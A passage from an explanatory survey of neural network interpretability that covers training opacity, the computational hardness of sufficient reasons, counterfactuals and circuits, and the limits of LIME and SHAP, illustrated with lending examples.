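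A small model may also be hard to understand because of its inputs. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose "item 17", an unlabelled number that the lender buys from a data broker, is above 0.4. Everyone can follow the rule, but nobody at the lender can say what it penalises. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls it semantic opacity when a model bases its decisions on features that have no interpretable meaning for the user. Søgaard's comparison with mass doesn't help here, because physicists know what mass is.

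### Full access to training

Søgaard thinks training is hard to understand mostly because its history is lost. He writes that what led a network to its final state is inaccessible without the training history, "but not in its presence", although he expects that history to be hard to summarise. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that having the training history is not enough. They use "learning opacity" to mean that we do not understand how the weights evolve during training, or the larger patterns that emerge. In one such pattern, called grokking, a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

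Developers have the exact update rule, data, settings and code used to train a network, whereas meteorologists rely on measurements of today's weather, in which tiny errors grow into large errors in the forecast. Stein and Raidl say that developers nevertheless lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee roughly what a choice will do without running the calculation. They trace this to three features that training shares with complex natural systems.

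Training is sensitive to how the program draws the random starting weights. In one cited experiment, changing one parameter of the distribution decided whether a network learned at all. In another, such changes altered test error by up to 12%.

Training also involves feedback, because each weight's next change depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights and so shifts with every change. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change during training, and have to rely on experiments, some of which other teams have failed to replicate.

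Finally, training is sensitive to the data and their order. After Koh and Liang imperceptibly altered one training image, the retrained model gave different predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a network that was insensitive to its data could not learn. They add that the opacity does not come from cognitive limitations. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because foreseeing results without calculating them is a cognitive ability. The example of starting weights also counts partly against their view. Kaiming He and colleagues, who ran the first of those experiments, had worked out mathematically how widely the starting weights of a ReLU network should vary, and their setting was the one that worked. That part of training is now fairly well understood.

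They have a stronger case when they say that a complete record is not an explanation. For Ann and Ben, the training log explains the weights because it has only two entries, but a log with billions of entries would leave its reader in the same position as the clerk.

### "It's not a black box"

In 2024 Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said that "we don't understand how neural networks work", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It*. The computer scientist Hill writes in *Bigger than a Blackbox* that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and calls it a "number-crunching white box". They can both be right, because Hill means the operations a network performs, and nobody disputes that those are known.

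Hill thinks that networks seem mysterious because we look for our own concepts in them. We expect a dog classifier to have a unit for a wet nose, and are baffled when we can't find one. But people may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head without realising it, and there is no reason why a machine should divide up the world as we do. This is a good warning against looking only for familiar concepts. Hill also calls the search for meaningful units misguided, which is a prediction that researchers can test by looking for them. Even if she is right, a network could be using regularities that have no everyday name but that a person could learn to describe.

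Bayesian Investor's blog post *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) makes a similar complaint, objecting to the phrases "black box" and "impossible to find out even in principle". It attributes most of the difficulty of understanding a trained network to the complexity of the information the network encodes. This explanation is close to Søgaard's.

*Deep neural networks are not opaque* uses theory to dispute Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that the matrices inside networks are opaque. It relies on a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, whose theory predicts how typical networks behave from their width, depth and distribution of starting weights. The theory can explain why very deep networks are difficult to train, much as the gas laws explain why a heated tyre gets harder. But the gas laws don't give the position of any particular molecule, and a lender who had mastered the textbook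 would still not know why the model refused one applicant.

A team at Western University (2025) that includes the mathematician Lyle Muller builds networks that perform specific tasks and whose governing equations the researchers can solve. The researchers do understand these networks, but they designed them to be solvable, and a network used by a bank or hospital usually won't be.

The philosophy of science raises a harder version of the challenge. The summary of an AI3SD talk, *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, points out that explanations in neuroscience often consist of the mechanism behind a phenomenon, and that designers of networks have complete access to the mechanism. They would therefore seem to have the explanation already. Creel's account suggests that access isn't enough, because explaining something by its mechanism requires picking out the parts that matter and saying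 what each does, as with "h1 counts the ones" in the XOR network. A printout of all the weights doesn't show which parts matter or what they do.

Some philosophers accept that networks are opaque and ask how much it matters. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity is not what limits how well scientists can use it to understand the world. Räz and Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that this depends on what understanding requires. They argue that if scientists need something close to a correct explanation of the phenomenon, it matters that the network is poorly understood.

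Doboszewski and Elder are concerned with reliability. They argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method for producing images of black holes, provided that they check the results independently with other methods. A lender can similarly check part of its model's record by counting how many approved applicants repay. It cannot check its refusals this way, because those applicants never get a loan to repay.

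## Is it provably harder to explain a network than to run it?

Running a trained network on one input takes roughly as many steps as the network has parameters. Explaining the output usually means knowing what the network would have done with other inputs. A form with 300 yes-or-no entries can be filled in about 2 × 10^90 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can try them all, and for several natural questions, complexity theorists have shown that no cleverer method is fast on every network, provided that a famous conjecture is true.

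### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with input size. Suppose a lender's model has refused an applicant.

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time (the class P) if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Running the model is a problem of this kind.
- A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time. For example, would changing at most three entries get the applicant approved? Anyone who names the right three can confirm it by running the model once.
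- A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. For example, does the applicant's income guarantee a refusal? One approved form with the same income proves that it doesn't.
- The class #P contains the problems of counting how many pieces of such evidence exist, such as how many ways of filling in the rest of the form lead to approval.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems that ask whether some choice works whatever happens afterwards. For example, are there three entries that guarantee a refusal whatever the others are?

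A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has published a proof. On 28 November 2026, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still called the question unsolved, while *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results. The hardness results below therefore depend on P differing from NP, or on similar conjectures.

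### Four questions about one decision

People often say that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than deep networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines whether complexity theory supports this by comparing how hard it is to answer questions about the outputs of different types of model. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Trees are strictly more "c-interpretable" than networks on a question if that question is in a lower complexity class for trees than for networks.

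They study four questions, which the small XOR network can illustrate. It outputs 1 on the input (1, 0).

*Minimum change required* is the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k features would change the output. For (1, 0), one flip is enough, because both (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0.

*Minimum sufficient reason* is the problem of deciding whether fixing some set of at most k features determines the output, whatever the other features are. Fixing only x1 at 1 isn't enough, because the output falls to 0 if x2 changes to 1. Fixing only x2 at 0 isn't enough either, because the output falls to 0 if x1 changes to 0. The smallest sufficient reason therefore contains both features.

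*Checking a sufficient reason* asks whether a particular set of features is enough. For x1 alone, the answer is no.

*Counting completions* means finding how many ways of filling in the remaining features give an output of 1. With x1 fixed at 1, one of the two completions gives an output of 1.

These answers required checking only four inputs, but each extra feature doubles the number. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard the questions are for perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and multilayer ReLU networks. A perceptron is a single unit with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

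| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are never easier to explain than perceptrons or decision diagrams, which fits the common belief. But decision diagrams can be hard to explain too. Short sufficient reasons are easier to find for perceptrons, while counting is easier for decision diagrams. If P equaled NP, the differences in the first three rows would disappear, though the differences in counting might remain.

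### Where the difficulty comes from

A points table shows why perceptrons are easy to explain. Suppose a lender requires 5 points and gives 4 for a steady job, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for owning a home and 1 for ten years with the bank. An applicant who has only the home and the ten years gets 3 points and is refused. A program ranks the entries by how much each contributes to the refusal, which puts the job first and the missed payments second. Changing the job entry would raise the total to 7, so the minimum change is one entry. To find the smallest sufficient reason, the program fixes entries in ranked order until the applicant would be refused even if all the other entries were favorable. Someone without a job could still reach 6 points, but someone with neither a job nor a clean payment record could reach only 3, so those two entries are the smallest sufficient reason.

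Counting is harder, because the program must find how many combinations of points reach the threshold. If the points are small whole numbers, the program can keep a tally for each possible total, which makes the task manageable again. For perceptrons in general, Barceló and colleagues show that a program can still approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this for multilayer networks in general.

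In a decision tree, a program can go through every endpoint marked "approve" and list what the refused applicant would have to change to reach it. Suppose there are three such lists: job and debts, debts and savings, and home. The minimum change is the shortest list, home. A sufficient reason must block all three routes to approval, so it needs at least one entry from each list. Debts and home together are enough. With thousands of overlapping lists, finding the fewest entries that block every route can take far too long, and the 2020 paper proves that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. The answers on the applicant's own path always form a sufficient reason, but finding out whether a shorter one exists is difficult.

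Networks are harder because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "and", and ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". A programmer can combine these into a network that outputs 1 exactly when a given formula is true. If the network outputs 0 on some input, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input makes the formula true, because only then is the output 0 whatever the features are. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

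A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the existing results and finds that these explanations are often hard to compute. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, even finding a change that is approximately the smallest is hard.

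### Shallow networks and circuits

The hardness results in the table already hold for networks with a few layers. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló's team used a finer theory that tracks the number of layers separately from the network's overall size. Under one further unproven assumption and a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they showed that finding minimum changes is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. But shallow networks can still be hard to explain, because finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard even with only one hidden layer, according to *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

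Adolfi and colleagues mainly study the inside of the network. Some researchers hope to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small part of it that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. Adolfi and colleagues call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output when the other units are removed. In the XOR network, h2 is 0 on the input (1, 0), so h1 is enough to produce the output of 1. But on (1, 1), removing h2 changes the output from 0 to 2. The circuit without h2 is therefore sufficient for (1, 0) but not for all inputs.

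Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all possible inputs. Even approximating the smallest such circuit is intractable in all five senses of approximation that the paper covers, and so is approximating the smallest set of units whose removal changes an output. White-box access doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who can see every unit still has to search through combinations of them.

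Some weaker questions about circuits are easy to answer. A program can quickly find units that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another. It can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one unit known to be indispensable, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Suppose a program deletes units one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion still worked, and it needed the unit deleted last, but its other units may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that practical search methods often find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why the results are sometimes larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

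### Combining simple models

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that ensembles can be hard to explain even if every member is tiny, or if there are only two members and both are linear. Suppose an ensemble approves an applicant only if both models do, and one requires at least 1,000,003 points while the other allows at most 1,000,003. Then the ensemble can approve someone only if some combination of points adds up to exactly 1,000,003. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete in general, although each model on its own is just a points table.

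A few decision trees are easier to combine. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations of endpoints, so a program can check them all. With hundreds of trees, there are too many combinations to check. The paper shows that several types of explanation can be computed in polynomial time when the number of trees is small.

An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results. In a neural additive model, each function is a small network. Many people consider such models interpretable because they can plot each feature's contribution on its own graph. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports that how hard an additive model is to explain depends on the values its features can take. If every feature has a short list of possible values, a program can try each value and rank the features, as with the points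 table. Finding a minimum change or a smallest sufficient reason then takes polynomial time. If the features are continuous and the functions are networks, both problems are intractable in general, because finding the lowest value of even one function can be hard.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found a practical way around this. Their program first ranks the features by how much each could affect the output within a chosen range of the input, using verification software that can prove bounds on a network's output. It then finds the smallest sufficient reason, and the number of further checks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Each check can still be hard in theory, but the ranking step uses small networks with a single input each. For an ordinary network, the number of checks can grow exponentially, and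 the paper describes the task as infeasible even on toy examples.

The guarantee is useful even when the graphs look clear. In one example from home-equity loan data, a small change to either of two features could reverse the positive output, though a reader of the graphs might conclude that a third feature alone guaranteed it.

### When the general question is easier

Explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one decision when the explanations are sufficient circuits, but Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found cases where it is easier. They allow an explanation to hold with a certain probability, such as 90%, instead of always. A local sufficient reason of this kind keeps one applicant's result the same with that probability when the other features vary. A global one does so on average over all applicants.

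Suppose a lender approves anyone with a job or a guarantor, and the four combinations are equally common. One applicant has a guarantor but no job, and is approved. If we fix nothing, a random applicant has a 75% chance of the same result. If we fix "no job", the chance falls to 50%, and if we also fix "has a guarantor", it rises to 100%. Adding a feature to a local explanation can therefore make it worse. The average over all applicants never falls when a feature is added. Here it is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with the job fixed and 100% with both fixed.

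This makes the search for a global explanation much simpler. A program can start with all the features and try dropping each in turn. If dropping a feature takes the average below the target, dropping it later would do so too, so one pass is enough. For neural networks, the method takes polynomial time if the average is over a fixed dataset, while the corresponding local problem is NP-hard. No feature in the resulting set can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. The paper also shows how to find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest.

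Features that are enough to explain a model's predictions on a fixed dataset may not be enough for all inputs. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examined a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction, but over all 4.3 billion possible inputs, 15 were needed. Simas could check every possible input because the tree divides them into a manageable number of regions. For models given as arbitrary logical circuits, even checking whether one input variable can be dropped is coNP-complete.

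A list of relevant features also doesn't show what the model does with them. There are limits on how much a description of the model's whole behaviour can be shortened. Rao (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on some inputs. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest program that computes something, not by the number of parameters. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* reaches a similar limit for exact, checkable explanations when their size includes everything needed to apply them. The long chain of XOR networks is consistent with both results, because a short program can compute it. The theorems don't give the length of the shortest program for a particular trained network.

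### What a perfect local explanation can tell us

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an exactly computed local explanation reveals about the model's other outputs, regardless of how long it took to compute. The recipient already knows what kind of model it is, such as a decision tree, and its output for one applicant, but many models fit that description. The explanation is informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of outputs, on a random sample of other applicants, that would otherwise have been possible.

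By this definition, many popular explanations are uninformative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. The gradient shows how the output responds to very small changes in each feature. If a nearly straight function has tiny wiggles, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle and give no information about applicants who differ even slightly. A counterfactual explanation might be that a refused applicant would have been approved with 5,000 euros more income. But a sufficiently irregular model could approve her at exactly 5,000 more and refuse her again at 5,001. Collecting any finite number of such explanations does not make them informative.

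Explanations become informative when the recipient knows a limit on the model's complexity, such as a tree's maximum depth or how quickly a function can change. The paper takes this as support for the conjecture that only simple functions have useful local explanations for every input. But the theorem on trees holds for any fixed maximum depth, including 1,000, so the functions it covers need not be simple in the ordinary sense. The proof also requires a sample with about as many applicants as the tree can have endpoints, which is 2^1,000 for a depth of 1,000. An explanation can therefore be informative in the formal sense but give the recipient almost no information.

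Explanations of complex models can also be informative if they come with a guarantee. If the lender guarantees that the counterfactual is the closest one, the applicant knows that everyone closer to her than the counterfactual is refused as well. A rule such as "everyone with an income below 20,000 and debts above 10,000 is refused" is informative if it has no exceptions. These guarantees are closely related to the minimum change and the sufficient reason, which are hard to compute or check for networks. Günther and colleagues point out that practical counterfactual methods search for a nearby point without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

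Their definition requires certainty, so the negative results are less damaging than they sound. An applicant who thinks a reversal at 5,001 euros is unlikely can still learn something from the counterfactual. The paper leaves such probabilistic reasoning to future work. It covers only tabular data, so its theorems do not apply directly to language models. It also accepts that uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs.

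### From worst cases to actual models

NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network of a given type, unless P equals NP, but some networks of that type can still be easy to explain. The XOR network belongs to the hard class, yet we answered all four questions about it by hand. A lender whose form has 20 yes-or-no entries can run its model on all of the roughly one million possible forms, so these theorems hardly affect that lender.

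For larger networks, the question is whether training tends to produce easy cases. Software often solves large NP-complete problems that arise in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such software to find some kinds of circuit. They acknowledge that trained networks might have a helpful internal structure, but think the experiments so far are evidence against this.

Polynomial time is also a poor measure of human effort, because it is defined relative to the model's size. If a lender turned its table of a million die rolls into a decision tree, a computer could quickly find the minimum change for any applicant, but the tree would still contain no policy to understand. Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about a subjective one. They do not claim that their formal notion is the right one, and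 they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions chosen.

A short answer may not mean much to the person who receives it, either. If a lender refuses anyone whose unlabelled "item 17" is above 0.4, that one number is a sufficient reason for a refusal but explains very little. Sufficient reasons also have to hold for combinations of features that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of employment. This can add irrelevant features to the explanation. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study a remedy: train a second model to recognise realistic inputs, and require the explanation to hold only for those. If the second model is a neural network, finding a sufficient reason can become NP-hard even when the model making the decisions is a small decision tree.

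## What can be learned about a model from its inputs and outputs alone?

An auditor who cannot inspect the inside of a lender's model can still send it applications and record the outputs. Exact answers about a network's behaviour are often too hard to compute, so most black-box methods use samples and approximations. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, date from 2016 and 2017. Researchers have since done much work on how informative their results are.

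### Testing behaviour

The simplest method is to test the model. The auditor can run it on past applications and compare the approval rates for men and women. She can also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the entry for sex. If the two applications get different decisions in 40 of 1,000 pairs, sex affects some of the model's decisions, regardless of how the model computes them.

These two tests can give different results. If the model marks down part-time workers, who are more often women, changing only the entry for sex has no effect, but approval rates for men and women still differ.

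Queries can be slow or expensive, so the choice of inputs matters. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for testing language models that return only a score between 0 and 1. The method uses a fixed pool of texts, each labelled with a group and a correct answer. It calculates a range for the difference in accuracy between groups, then chooses which texts to send next in order to narrow that range.

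In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) expect large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. But a refused applicant can't learn from such statistics which entries on her application counted against her.

### Surrogates and LIME

A surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree or a weighted sum, that imitates the black box. A program runs the black box on many inputs and fits the surrogate to the outputs, treating them as correct answers.

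The result can depend on the type of surrogate. For the XOR network on inputs of zeros and ones, the best-fitting weighted sum gives both inputs a weight of zero and always outputs 0.5, as if neither input mattered. A decision tree that checks both inputs on every path reproduces all four outputs.

A simple model that cannot imitate the black box everywhere may still do so near one input, as *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) points out. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure for explaining one output:

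1. Describe the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains.
2. Create thousands of variations, for example by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on every variation.
4. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, so that errors on nearby variations count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

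Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is a variation of the original input x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. Each variation is weighted by its closeness to x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a separate collection of websites about religion. A version trained without many of these misleading words was less accurate on the original test (88.6%) but more accurate on the websites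 (69.0%). Most crowd workers who saw explanations for both versions picked the one that did better on the websites.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue the classifier was using rose from 12 to 25. But the same students answered both times, with no comparison group, and the researchers had planted an obvious flaw. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that LIME can expose crude shortcuts than subtle ones.

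Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The XOR network has this problem at (1, 0). Suppose LIME adds small random amounts to both inputs. The output falls whether the inputs' sum rises above 1 or drops below it, so the best-fitting weights are both about zero. If the neighbourhood is small enough, both weights are 1 at (0.4, 0.3) and −1 at (0.8, 0.7).

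### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them to divide a model's output among its input features, in a method called SHAP.

Imagine that someone reveals an applicant's features one at a time. Before the first, the best guess at the output is the model's average output. Each new feature moves the guess, until all the features are known and the guess equals the actual output. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which it moves the guess, over every possible order. The formula is

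φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the XOR network at (1, 0), let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other.

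| What is known | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | 1 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 comes first leaves the guess at 0.5, and the other then raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and the two values add up to the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.5.

Whether each input raises or lowers the output depends on the other input. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x2 is 1. The two equal positive Shapley values don't show this reversal, and suggest instead that each input raises the output by itself. The model 0.5 + 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, in which the inputs don't interact, has the same output at (1, 0), the same average and the same Shapley values, so nobody could use the explanation to tell the two models apart.

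Some newer methods report interactions between inputs separately. For the XOR network, such a method can assign 0 to each input alone and 0.5 to the pair. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) separates interactions when explaining the change from one input to a counterfactual one.

Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers plus the model's average output must equal its actual output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's number must not fall. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects that Shapley's framework assumes an additive structure, and that practitioners rarely check whether this assumption holds.

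The theorem also doesn't specify what "missing" means. SHAP fills in missing features from background data, so the attributions depend on which data is used. In the XOR example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0 if the only background input is (0, 0), and the values swap if it is (1, 1). Both attributions are correct Shapley values for the same output.

The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, and computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the values by sampling sets of features and fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it derives its closeness weights from the Shapley formula.

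### What an attribution leaves open

A feature can get a Shapley value of zero even if it alone determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the input (1, 1), fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason, and x2 has no effect once x1 is fixed. Before either value is revealed, the guess is the average output over all four inputs, 0.75. Revealing x1 first raises the guess by 0.25, to 1, and revealing x2 then leaves it unchanged. Revealing x2 first raises the guess by 0.5, to 1.25, and revealing x1 then lowers it by 0.25, to 1. The Shapley value averages each input's effects over the two orders, so x1 gets 0 because its effects cancel, while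 x2 gets 0.25. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation as a general weakness of local Shapley values.

Létoffé and colleagues call this a critical flaw and propose replacing the average output in the formula with a test of whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. If a set scores 1 when it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. This matches what people usually mean by "the feature that decided it", but sufficient reasons are hard to check for neural networks. The original SHAP values are calculated correctly, but they measure how an average changes, and that average includes inputs where x1 is 0 and x2 matters a great deal.

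*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can predict how the output would respond if a feature changed. Its main theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the background data. It is linear if, when the features don't interact, it treats each one as if it were alone.

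Suppose a lender's model uses only one feature, income, and gives a score of 0.4 to an applicant who earns £30,000. Completeness requires the attribution to equal her score minus the average score, so if the average is also 0.4, her income gets an attribution of zero. Yet the score could be rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at £30,000, because the model's behaviour at much higher incomes can always bring the average back to 0.4. The proof constructs models in this way for any number of features, combining any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution.

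By the theorem, no rule for reading such attributions can beat random guessing on every model in the class. This holds only for classes rich enough to contain these constructions, such as moderately large ReLU networks. Linear models are too simple. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' relative risk, an inference that is not valid in general.

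Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the constructed ones, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions based on SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

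The experiment on direction is a little unfair to SHAP. It assumes that a high attribution means raising the feature will raise the output, which can be wrong even for a weighted sum. In the model 0.5 + 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, the input x2 gets +0.25 at (1, 0) because it is below its average, although raising it lowers the output. A careful reader could correct for this, but the paper cites published work that interprets attributions in much the same way, and the theorem rules out a reliable correction for rich classes of models.

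Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. Any bump in the output that reaches 0.01 must then be at least 0.02 wide, so a random test value has a 40% chance of hitting it, and five tests will find it 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, the chance per test falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of finding the bump requires roughly 20,000 queries. This method works only if we know a limit on how fast the output can change.

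### Disagreement, instability and concealment

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

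The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals, on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings).

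The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the XOR network at (1, 0), LIME gives each input about 0 and SHAP gives each 0.25, because LIME describes the effect of very small changes to the inputs, while SHAP compares the output with the average output. The mistake is to read both results as "how important the feature was".

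An explanation's scores can also change for reasons the recipient is never told. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel then replaced each age with the middle of an age band before the model received it, using six different sets of bands, and explained the predictions for 120 people. SHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs for all six sets of bands, while LIME's did for only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran it.

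Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP value for age but no change in their predicted class. Some of the change may be legitimate, since the model received a different age. The ranking of the features barely changed, which suggests that a ranking is safer to report than the values.

Feature-importance rankings become unreliable when a lender retrains its model on closely correlated features. Suppose income and rent carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. The lender must then accept a ranking that changes between the models, accept one that is unfaithful to at least one of them, or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formalizes this conflict as a theorem with a computer-checked proof.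 The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single model.

A model's owner may also want the explanation to mislead. LIME and SHAP query the model with altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person, and a model can treat these inputs differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on reoffending, violent crime and credit to build models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. The explanations made these models look harmless. An auditor would still have noticed the bias immediately, without looking inside the models, by comparing their decisions on real records across races or genders.

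Researchers have also started using SHAP on features extracted from inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's rankings of these features with their measured effects and finds that the two often disagree. SHAP detected the features behind an added expression of sentiment fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.52 and 0.51 for deleted sentiment.

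### Counterfactual explanations

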